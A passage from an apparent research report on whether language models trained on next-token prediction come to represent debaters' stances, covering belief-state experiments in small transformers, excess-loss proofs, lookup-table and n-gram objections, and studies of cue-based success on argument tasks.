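These savings are dozens of times the 0.014 bits in the invented case, but they reflect everything a person's posts reveal, such as their job, dialect and favourite subjects, and how much comes from stance is unknown. When both models were trained further to label tweets as for, against or neutral on five issues, the version with access to earlier posts scored 71.1 out of 100 and ordinary GPT-2 scored 68.6. The difference was statistically significant by the 2022 paper's test but not by the 2024 paper's.

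Zhou, Meitus and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uniqueness and Divisiveness of Presidential Discourse*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 35 US presidential debates, with the speaker's name before each sentence. They then compared each sentence's loss under the right name with its average loss under other candidates' names. Donald Trump's sentences showed the largest difference. He shares a party with nearly half the candidates, so much of this difference probably comes from his manner of speaking rather than his party's positions.

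The result doesn't show how much knowing the speaker helps a predictor, for two reasons. First, Zhou and colleagues scored the model on the same debates they had trained it on, so the right name may have helped it recall sentences it had already seen. Second, a wrong name hurts prediction more than no name does. In the invented case, a predictor with the wrong stance loses 1.92 bits per marked word, nearly twice as much as one with no stance.

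A model's loss also varies with the speaker's party when the model is given no label. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this in many languages, using texts of similar length for each party. On Portuguese parliamentary speeches, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an average loss of 521 bits per text for the Socialist Party and 592 for the far-right party Chega.

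There were nine parties, so knowing the party would save an ideal predictor at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits per text, if it started with all nine equally likely. Llama is not ideal and might gain more than that, but most of this 71-bit gap probably has another cause. Perhaps Llama had seen less text like Chega's in training.

### Would training find so small a gain?

A token is typically four or five characters long, so 0.014 bits per token is about 0.003 bits per character. On Gwern's rough scale, this is less than the saving from choosing the right pronoun but about 30 times the saving from keeping an argument relevant. However, it applies only within debates. If one token in 100 of the training text comes from debates like the invented one, the average saving across all the text is 0.00014 bits per token, or about 0.00003 bits per character, which is well below Gwern's smallest figure.

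An average like this makes the gain look harder to find than it is, because training adjusts the network using its losses on individual tokens, and the avoidable loss at a marked word is 0.278 bits. Two marked words from the same speaker match 68% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who suspected a connection would need only about 30 pairs for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors, and a training corpus could contain millions. But nothing singles out this connection during training, which adjusts the network to a vast number of regularities at once, and the network has limited capacity for storing them.

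Knowing a writer's position also helps to predict different words in each debate. The sides on road pricing differ in their use of "charge" and "tax", while a debate about vaccines has other loaded words. A network has to learn these words separately for each question, and it may never learn them for a question that comes up only a few dozen times. Keeping a separate count for each speaker works the same way for every question, so a network could learn to do it from common debates and reuse the method in rare ones.

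Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that larger models make gains that smaller ones don't. They prompted models that had no extra training on tweets with phrases such as "As a Democrat, I think Joe Biden is". They then used the continuations to work out which party was more favourable to each of 30 people and groups in a national survey.

GPT-2 was right on 72% to 77% of them, depending on the wording, hardly better than the 70% it would have got by always answering "Democrats". GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, was right on 83% to 93%. So GPT-3 had learned much more about what each party's supporters say. But averaging the positivity of tweets that mentioned each surname also scored 93%, so a network could have learned this by associating names with positive or negative words.

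The most controlled evidence comes from an artificial language. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices of rules. The grammar of each sequence was a latent variable, like a speaker's stance. They trained some networks on the sequences alone, and others with one, three or all five of the rule choices written at the start of about half the sequences. When those labels were also present in testing, the networks' loss was much lower, which is a small-scale example of premise 2.

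When the researchers tested the networks without labels, their losses were within 0.0005 of one another at every position examined, but they differed greatly in how well they inferred the grammar. After five tokens, a probe could identify the grammar in the network trained without labels, but it did about as well as chance on those trained with three or five labels. Given five tokens to continue, the network trained without labels produced grammatical sequences 81% of the time, while the network trained with all five labels produced none. Given 50 tokens, the two did about equally well.

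This result supports premise 3 in one respect. Plain next-token prediction taught a network to infer the latent variable from very little text, and failures appeared only when labels in training made the inference less necessary. Most writing has no such labels, though many parliamentary transcripts list the speaker's party.

The result is also a reason not to rely on average loss alone, because networks with almost the same average loss can differ in whether they infer the latent variable from a short text. If a network failed to track stance in the invented debates, its loss on those debates would be 0.014 bits per token too high, which a careful test would detect. Averaged over all the training text, the excess would be only 0.00014 bits per token, which is smaller than the differences in loss between these networks.

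The same may be true of training on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's web address before its text made training up to 33% faster. But Higuchi and colleagues point out that the method does not lower the training loss.

These experiments don't show whether networks learn frequent regularities before rare ones, or how rare a regularity can be before networks fail to learn it. Researchers could test this by training networks on text with two opposed speakers, varying the frequency of the marked words from one token in 20 to one in 20,000, and measuring the loss on those words alone, late in each text. The loss would be about 0.72 bits per marked word for a network that kept track of each speaker, and about 1 bit for one that pooled the speakers' words.

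## Whether good prediction requires an internal representation

Higuchi and colleagues' networks had almost the same average loss, but only some of them could infer the grammar from a few tokens. Premise 4, that a network cannot capture the predictive gain from speakers' positions without representing them, therefore needs its own argument, though part of the premise has a short proof.

### What a low loss proves

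Divide the text so far into the nearby text, such as the last 100 tokens, and the distant text before it. The uncertainty about the next token that remains after reading the nearby text is the conditional entropy H(next | nearby). A predictor that ignores the distant text cannot have an average loss below this, while one that reads everything can get down to H(next | nearby, distant). The difference is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the distant text, given the nearby text:

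I(next; distant | nearby) = H(next | nearby) − H(next | nearby, distant)

A predictor's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest possible average loss. If a predictor ignores the distant text, its excess loss is at least the conditional mutual information I(next; distant | nearby), and the best such predictor achieves this minimum. Any predictor with a smaller excess loss must therefore give probabilities that depend on the distant text.

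Suppose the speaker at the meeting has used one marked word ("charge" or "tax") in the distant text and none in the nearby text. At the next marked word, the lowest possible loss is 0.904 bits, and a predictor that ignores the distant text has a loss of 1 bit. The difference, 0.096 bits, is the mutual information. The mutual information approaches 0.278 bits as the number of marked words in the distant text grows.

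The same reasoning applies inside a network. The output layer, the last stage, turns the final activations into probabilities. If two texts call for different predictions but produce the same final activations, the output layer must give both the same compromise prediction. Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that the excess loss is then at least the average divergence between the right predictions and the compromise. In the example, the right probabilities for "charge" are 0.68 and 0.32, the compromise is 0.5, and the excess loss is again 0.096 bits.

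The argument also applies to imperfect networks. If using the distant text lowers the best achievable loss at a marked word by 0.278 bits, and a network's excess loss there is 0.1 bits, its final activations must carry at least 0.178 bits of information about the distant text that the nearby text doesn't supply.

But distant text often improves prediction very little. In the invented speech, earlier words help predict later ones only through the stance, so the past and the future share at most 1 bit of information. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) shows that the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens then has an average excess loss of at most 1/ℓ bits per token, or 0.001 bits when ℓ is 1,000. Those 1,000 tokens contain about 50 marked words, which are enough to infer the stance. The earlier proof matters more when a speaker announces a side in the opening sentence and gives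 few clues afterwards.

### What a low loss leaves open

The proof shows that the predictions depend on the distant text, but not which features of that text matter. They could be the topic, the speaker's dialect or the spelling of a name. A model could use the first page of a debate to greatly improve its predictions of later text without using any information about who supports what.

Even when prediction depends on the stance, a network can use the evidence in different ways. It could keep a running count of how far "charge" leads "tax". It could recount all the earlier marked words each time. If there were only ten marked words, it could memorise a table with an entry for each of the 1,024 possible sequences. All these methods give the same probabilities, and therefore the same loss.

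A network might estimate a speaker's stance instead of storing a table of word associations, because it would then have fewer associations to learn. Suppose supporters and opponents differ in their use of 50 pairs of words. A network that links every pair directly to every pair has to learn 2,500 associations. If it first estimates the stance and then predicts words from that estimate, it needs only 100, with 50 linking the word pairs to the stance and 50 linking the stance to the word pairs. A network with limited capacity would benefit from estimating the stance, but one with room for 2,500 associations could do without it.

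Moreover, the final activations only have to encode the probability of each possible next token. At a marked word, this could be just a probability of 0.8 for "charge" and 0.2 for "tax". Such a forecast covers less than a stance, which bears on everything the speaker goes on to say.

### Belief states in small transformers

The theory of belief states covers this longer horizon, because a belief state must contain enough information to predict the whole continuation, not only the next token.

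Researchers usually study belief states with a hidden Markov model, an imaginary machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and each new token x updates it:

new belief = old belief × T(x), rescaled to add up to 1

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The invented speaker is a simple case that has two hidden states, "for" and "against", and never moves between them.

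One type of network, the recurrent network, does need a belief state to predict optimally. It reads one token at a time and retains only a state of fixed size. If two different texts leave it in the same state, it will make the same predictions after both, whatever tokens follow. If the probabilities of possible continuations differ between the two texts, some of those predictions will be wrong, and the loss will be above the minimum. So a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must have different states for texts whose continuations have different probabilities.

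Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can reread the earlier text at every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, cite a theorem about recurrent networks like the one above and call its implication for transformers "much less obvious". They investigated it by experiment, using a process called Mess3 with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C:

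1. They trained a small transformer on sequences from the process, with next-token prediction as its only task.
2. They ran the possible input sequences through it and recorded the final activations, 64 numbers for each token.
3. They calculated the exact belief state for each sequence, which they could do because they had designed the process.
4. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities in the belief state.

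Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, and the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal there. The regression recovered this fractal from the activations. The error was similar when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any activations. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

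A second process tested whether the transformer retained information it did not need yet. The process repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the third depends on both. A first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 therefore lead to different belief states with the same next-token prediction.

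The transformer represented such cases separately. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states recovered from the activations. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. However, the researchers could not recover the belief states well from any single layer, only from the activations of all the layers together.

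These transformers learned from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, which are tiny compared with a debate. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the networks used the belief states. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear representation that training produced was not necessary for predicting that process.

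### A perfect predictor without a belief state

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *The Belief State Transformer*. Suppose every text is either ACA or BCB, with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a network can have the same final activations after A as after B and still predict C with certainty. It can then predict the third letter by looking back at the first and repeating it. Its total loss is 1 bit, all on the first letter, and no predictor can do better. Yet its state after the first letter is not a belief state, because it doesn't distinguish texts that will end in A from those that will end in B.

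By Theorem 3, a perfect next-token predictor can lack a belief state at the input to its output layer for some distributions of text. For example, a debater might say "I am against the scheme" and then thank the chair with a stock phrase. While the network predicts that phrase, its final activations need not represent the speaker's side.

Their Theorem 4 shows that training a network to predict several tokens ahead does not guarantee belief states either. Their example has four equally likely texts: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. These can be read as debates in which D means that two speakers will choose the same word and S means that they will choose different ones. After the opening letter, each speaker's word is equally likely to be A or B, whether the letter was D or S. A network that predicts each position separately can therefore treat D and S alike, and at that point it can predict each speaker's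 word as well as possible without representing whether the two disagree.

The theorems are consistent with the experiments. The theorems establish that some perfect predictors have no belief states in their final activations, while the experiments show that some small networks do form belief states in training. The second experiment also illustrates Theorem 3, since the belief states were poorly represented in the final layer.

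Transformers can manage without a stored summary because attention lets them read information from earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how attention works in transformers trained on variants of Mess3. Each earlier token pulls towards one corner of the triangle, with a strength that falls exponentially with the token's distance from the current position and hardly depends on what the other tokens are. Attention adds up these pulls, and the next stage of the network converts the sum, which is not yet a belief state, into a close match for one.

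So the network computes a belief state without updating the one from the previous token. It could handle the invented speech similarly. Each marked word shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, so a network could add up the evidence from scratch whenever it needed the total.

The network's ability to reread earlier text weakens the case that it stores a summary of each speaker's position. The excess-loss argument still implies that the relevant information must reach the final activations at the marked word. But a researcher who trained a probe on the activations where the speaker thanks the chair might find no trace of the speaker's side, even though the network will use that information two sentences later.

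Adding up separate contributions also has limits, because the order of the evidence matters as well as the total if a speaker changes sides halfway through. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes attention as highly effective at retrieving past tokens, but says transformers can be unreliable at tracking a changing state. It lists the structure of arguments among the things that need such tracking.

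### Training tasks that do require belief states

Hu and colleagues designed a training task that does require belief states for perfect prediction. Their model has one network that reads the beginning of a text forwards and another that reads the end backwards, and it uses both to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. They prove that if the model does this perfectly for every beginning and end, the forward network's state after any beginning is a belief state. If the possible texts are ACA and BCB, for example, the model has to predict the last letter after seeing only the first, so the forward network's state after A must differ from its state after B.

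Hu and colleagues tested the new model on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the path to a given goal. The ordinary transformers they trained learned to pick a path at random, so with five paths they were right at most a fifth of the time, while the new model learned to solve the puzzle. Transformers can represent the solution, so Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training. This also counts against premise 3, because it shows that training can miss a gain even when the network could have captured it.

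*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation. During training, a small helper network predicts the transformer's next final activations from its current ones and the next token. Suppose the transformer again had the same activations after A as after B. The next letter is C either way, so the helper would get the same input in both cases. But the activations after AC and BC have to differ, so the helper couldn't predict both correctly, and training would push the transformer to produce different activations after A and B. The researchers prove that if both the next token and the next activations are predicted perfectly, the activations form a belief state.

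They changed the objective because an ordinary transformer can attend directly to earlier text, so training does not push it to compress that text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses their method for the same reason.

Teoh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 91 million random routes through Manhattan, written out turn by turn:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With next-latent prediction |
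|---|---|---|
| Likeliest next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after different routes to the same junction | 65% | 71% |

Both models passed the single-turn test, but neither had a perfect map. In about a third of cases, the ordinary model's continuation from the same junction to the same destination depended on the route it had taken to the junction. This is the opposite of the fault in ACA and BCB, because the model distinguished histories that it should have treated alike. The single-turn test checks only whether the turn the model rates most likely is legal, so a score of 100% does not mean the model had the lowest possible log loss.

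On ordinary text, the extra objective slightly worsened prediction. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web pages, it raised perplexity from 10.52 to between 10.83 and 10.88, which is an increase in loss of 0.04 to 0.05 bits per token. That increase is about three times the saving from tracking the stance in the invented debate. No real model meets the theorem's conditions exactly, but training a network towards belief states evidently does not guarantee better prediction.

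### Interacting speakers and natural text

Debaters respond to one another, whereas the early experiments used single processes. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers on the joint output of two artificial agents. Each agent was an automaton with a hidden memory and took the other's output as its input. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two belief states lay in separate parts of the activations.

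The researchers also tested whether the network used these states, which the 2024 study had not done. They replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different sequence would have produced, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what they should be under the new belief. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

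Keeping the agents separate takes far fewer dimensions. In a version of the game of telephone with N agents, separate beliefs need 8N dimensions, while a single joint belief needs 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is 40 instead of 59,048. With three to five agents, the networks mainly used close to the number of dimensions that separate beliefs need. This saving can disappear if the network receives only one side of the exchange. In one such process, the belief state needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8.

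A network trained on debates might keep a separate record for each debater, but finding two separable belief states in it would not prove that the text came from two speakers. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, even if two agents did not produce it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers first learn to split a process into independent parts, even when the split loses information, and only later recover what was lost, so some of the separation may reflect the way transformers learn.

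The evidence from natural-looking text is more limited. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction changed to a neighbouring one. A smaller model then learned from scratch to predict the text. A probe on its activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing process. The fit to the ideal observer's belief state had an R² of 0.49.

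Most of that fit did not depend on learning how the hidden variable moved. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. Jerpelea attributes only the difference, about 0.08, to the first model having learned the ring. The rest could come from recognising the kind of words that are more likely under each direction. The planted variable was also easier to detect than the stance in the invented debate, since each token supplied roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about it.

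*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states without a planted variable. Evidence from both prediction and intervention supported interpreting one group of internal features as representing belief states. The paper calls its findings preliminary and notes that a group of features can also form the expected shape by dividing up the range of some other variable.

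### When a state counts as a representation

Even if a network has an internal state that helps it predict what each side will say, whether that state represents anyone's position is partly a philosophical question that good prediction alone does not settle.

Good prediction does not determine how a network stores its information. Hong shows that any invertible linear transformation of the final activations, with a matching change to the output layer, leaves every prediction the same. In the earlier example of two disagreeing speakers, a predictor needs a and b, the lead of "charge" over "tax" in each speaker's words. A network could store these two numbers, or it could store their sum a + b and difference a − b. A linear probe would find either pair in either network, because each number in one pair is a linear combination of the numbers in the other. The question of which pair the network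 "really" stores may therefore have no useful answer.

Another difficulty is that predicting text requires distinguishing positions only as far as they lead to different words. If two people support the charge for different reasons but would say exactly the same things, a model can predict both perfectly without telling them apart.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria for when an informative state becomes a representation, drawn from the philosopher Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing*. This report's definition of "representation" already includes two of them, information and use. The third is that the pattern of activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

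Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire. A network meets this requirement even more easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. By the same reasoning, a network that merely copied the shopkeeper's speech into its activations would have all the information the speech contains about the shopkeeper's stance.

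Showing that a network uses an internal representation is harder than showing that it has one, and whether the network uses it depends on the task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a navigating network with an internal compass. When the researchers disabled the compass, the network still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Someone who checked only whether its moves were legal would have concluded that it did not use the compass. Similarly, a network that lost track of the speakers' stances might still produce fluent sentences, so researchers need to test how well it predicts the words that depend on stance.

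The third criterion, the possibility of error, is controversial. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain success and misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither explains anything by itself, so the test need not include this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also consider it redundant for their purposes. Their own criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use concern what a model itself believes, but a state that represents an opponent's stance has to be accurate about what that stance is, whether or not the opponent is right.

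For debates, the possibility of error is worth keeping because it helps to show what a state is about. Suppose a supporter of the road charge says "tax" three times in a row, and the network's state then corresponds to odds of 64 to 1 that the speaker is an opponent. The state is wrong if it represents the speaker's stance, but correct if it only records the words. These two descriptions lead to different predictions only when there is evidence of the stance besides the word count, as when the speaker adds "and I support this tax". A state that only counted words would then move further towards "opponent", while one that tracked the stance should move back.

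## What word counts, templates and lookup can achieve

A sceptic who rejects premise 4 needs a predictor that does well on debates without representing anyone's position. Such a predictor is easy to describe if its size is unlimited.

### A table of every conversation

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that passes for a person in an hour of typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers first list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block concluded that the machine would reply sensibly to anything but have "the intelligence of a toaster", because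 the programmers had done all the thinking.

A similar table could predict debates. It would list the correct probability of each next token after every possible opening, so its log loss would be as low as possible. But it would have no internal state shared across supporters' speeches. To make the shopkeeper talk like an opponent, someone would have to separately rewrite every row in which the shopkeeper speaks. The table is therefore a counterexample to premise 4 if that premise covers every conceivable predictor.

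McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects Block's verdict on the machine. He points out that nobody has to write the table by hand. Someone could start with a program that models a human mind and automatically replace its computation with stored answers until only a table was left. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with any mental states we would have credited to the original program. For debates, the original program might have tracked positions, but the tracking would have happened while the table was being built, and the finished table would contain only the results.

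The more common reply is that the table is too big. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, which allows 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. A sceptic about premise 4 can't use that answer, because the premise concerns networks that people could train. If only two tokens were plausible at each point in a 300-token speech, there would be 2^300 possible speeches, or about 10^90, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 × 10^9 adjustable numbers.

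People can build a smaller table by counting words in real text. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it:

P(next word | last n − 1 words) = count(last n − 1 words, then next word) / count(last n − 1 words)

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says an n-gram model would work perfectly if n could span many pages and every reasonable sentence appeared several times in the corpus. In practice, a Google search for a reasonable sentence usually finds no exact match, and the book puts the realistic limit for n at four or five words. Given "London is the biggest city in", a 3-gram model predicts the next word from "city in" alone.

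*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the infini-gram model, which has no fixed n. It finds the longest ending of the text that occurs somewhere in the training corpus and counts what came next. For the shopkeeper's unfinished sentence, that ending might be "the centre today is the", which omits "I grant that", the mention of Ms Okafor and everything else that reveals the shopkeeper's side. On a new speech, lookup therefore tends to discard the evidence a predictor needs to infer the stance.

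This reply rules out word-for-word lookup, but it does not rule out a small program that works on unseen speeches without tracking positions, such as one that counts loaded words. Block suggests a hybrid machine with fewer stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords such as "father". To show that a network does more than apply such tricks, researchers need to test it on texts where the tricks fail.

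A network can also combine lookup with other computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a memory called Engram to a language model. As *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains, Engram uses the last few tokens to retrieve a stored list of numbers, and the network's current activations determine how much of it to use. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies similar tables. In such a network, the table might make "parking" more likely after "the cost of", and activations that carried the speaker's stance could strengthen or weaken that effect.

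### Form without intent

Another sceptical argument, from Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*, is that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent behind it. In their best-known example, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the statistical patterns of their messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but it cannot help when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

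If Bender and Koller are right, a network trained only on transcripts of the meeting never learns what the shopkeeper is trying to do by speaking. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, says that their claim has led to debate and "sometimes outright confusion". Part of the difficulty is that the octopus story includes a prediction about behaviour, while the definition of meaning does not. Current chatbots readily give advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the prediction. However, their developers usually train them on more than plain text, and the claim is limited to systems trained only to predict strings.

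Andreas's claim C1 suggests the reply that a network could infer intentions from the words they shape, much as Higuchi and colleagues' network inferred the grammar without seeing any labels. Bender and Koller could answer that Higuchi's network recovered a pattern in strings, whereas an intention is about something outside the strings.

Even if that answer is correct, it doesn't show that a network lacks an internal model of disagreement. A clerk who can't read Hungarian could still sort Hungarian letters by sender and notice which senders repeat the same slogans. Similarly, a network could keep two debaters apart and predict what each will say without connecting the word "car" to any car. Bender and Koller's argument would then limit what the network's states are about, without showing that the network mixes up the two sides.

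### Cues in place of arguments

The objection with the most experimental support is that language models have often succeeded at argument tasks for the wrong reasons. The classic case is *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), which tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in missing words. The task concerned warrants, the usually unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody is forced to use it. One candidate warrant is that other search engines don't redirect users to Google, and the other is that they all do.

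The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. Here that is the first warrant, since the second would make the reason support the opposite claim. After further training on 1,210 examples, BERT was right 77% of the time in its best run, only three points below people with no training in the task.

Niven and Kao suspected that particular words in the warrants were giving the answers away. They defined three measures for such a cue:

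- **Applicability** is the number of examples in which the cue appears in one of the two candidate warrants but not in the other.
- **Productivity** is the proportion of those examples in which the candidate containing the cue is correct.
- **Coverage** is the applicability divided by the total number of examples.

With two candidates, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. A program that chose the candidate with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would be right 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the time. On the test examples alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so BERT must also have used other cues.

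Niven and Kao trained versions of BERT on examples that lacked the claim or the reason, to test how well the model could perform using cues. These examples did not contain a complete argument to assess.

| What BERT received | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both candidates | 77% |
| Reason and both candidates | 75% |
| Claim and both candidates | 73% |
| Both candidates only | 71% |
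| Claim, reason and both candidates, with cues balanced | 53% |

For the last row, Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other candidate correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant has to be that all other search engines redirect to it. Each candidate is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a program that looks only at the candidates must score 50%. BERT, which they had trained on the original examples, averaged 50%.

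Niven and Kao concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's success. They added the gains from the reason (four points) and the claim (two points) to the 71% from the candidates alone. This calculation is only suggestive, because the figures are the best of 20 runs that varied widely. The result on the balanced examples is much stronger evidence.

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) found a similar problem on a larger scale in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*. They trained four models to tell whether a sentence contains an argument, using 17 datasets of essays, scientific papers, presidential debates, tweets and other texts. Three were standard models (BERT and two close relatives). The fourth, WRAP, had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic.

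When models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, the best macro F1 scores averaged 0.79. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth helped somewhat, with averages between 0.63 and 0.66.

Feger and colleagues also removed function words, discourse markers such as "because", and punctuation. This cut about half the words, including most of those that show how an argument fits together. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". In the tests across datasets, the standard models lost at most 0.02, while WRAP lost 0.05. The standard models had apparently relied mainly on what the sentences were about.

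Their scores across datasets were already low, so they could not fall much. But the result was similar within most single datasets, where scores were higher. On medical abstracts, for instance, the best score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. The main exception was a dataset that identified arguments by five markers, including "if" and "but", where the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59. So these models could learn to use function words when the labels depended on them.

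Another cause of the drop between datasets is that they define arguments differently. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still lose points on a dataset that used another.

### What classifiers show about next-token training

In both studies, researchers took a network already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on a small set of labelled examples. This further training reinforces anything that predicts the label. If "not" and a few similar words are enough to predict it, nothing in the training makes the network use whatever else it may have learned about arguments. The failures therefore show what the classifier used, which could be much less than the original network contained.

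Next-token training also rewards cues, but a cue has to predict much more text to be useful there. The presence of "not" can be enough to choose between two warrants, but it can't predict the next 300 words of a speech. The network also has to predict court opinions, forum threads and many other kinds of text, so a cue that works in only one dataset reduces its overall prediction error very little. However, the network should first learn cues that work in all kinds of text, and one of these is that recently used words are likely to recur.

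These studies are therefore weak evidence that today's language models fail to track positions. They are more useful for interpreting success, since scoring 77% on an argument task turned out to require no understanding of the arguments.

### How much n-grams reproduce

Researchers can also compare a model's next-token predictions with counts from its training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories and tried to match its predictions with n-gram rules. Each rule takes up to the last seven tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For example, one rule might require "tired" two tokens before the one being predicted and allow any token in between.

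The best rule for each token had the same top prediction as the transformer 78% of the time, or 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. However, Nguyen chose the best rule for each token from up to 378 after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single rule that always used the longest match of up to seven tokens agreed with the transformer on the stories only 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

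The choice of rule could itself depend on the speaker's position. After "what keeps most people out of the centre today is the", one rule might predict "traffic" and another "cost". Some rule would match whichever word the network predicted, but choosing the right rule in advance would require knowing which side the shopkeeper was on.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided choosing a rule for each word. They compared over 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with up to 12 billion parameters, and used the same three quantities throughout:

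- how common the word is;
- its 5-gram probability, based on the four words before it;
- how similar its meaning is to that of the earlier words in the sentence.

A weighted sum of these explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities early in training. That share fell later in training but remained at least half, even for the largest models. Larger models' predictions also diverged further from the simplest statistics. Similarly, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

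Michaelov and colleagues tested words in single sentences, with no earlier speech from which a model could infer a position, so their results don't show that simple statistics account for at least half of what it takes to predict a debate. Also, in the invented debate from earlier, a predictor could match an n-gram model exactly on 19 tokens out of 20 and still get the full benefit of tracking the speaker on the rest.

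A study of artificial languages gives the sceptic better support. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) tested transformers on invented languages, each produced by a process with hidden states, which they had to work out from example strings in the prompt. The predictions of large transformers were closer to those of a 3-gram model based on the prompt (a distance of 0.21, where 0 means identical) than to those of a standard method for estimating hidden states (0.31) or to the true probabilities (0.36).

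This seems to conflict with earlier work in which Shai and colleagues found belief states in small transformers. But those transformers were trained at length on one process, while these were given a new language in every prompt. Perhaps networks learn to track the hidden states of familiar processes and rely on something closer to counting when a process is new. If so, a network might track positions in common debates but not in unusual ones.

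### Four tests

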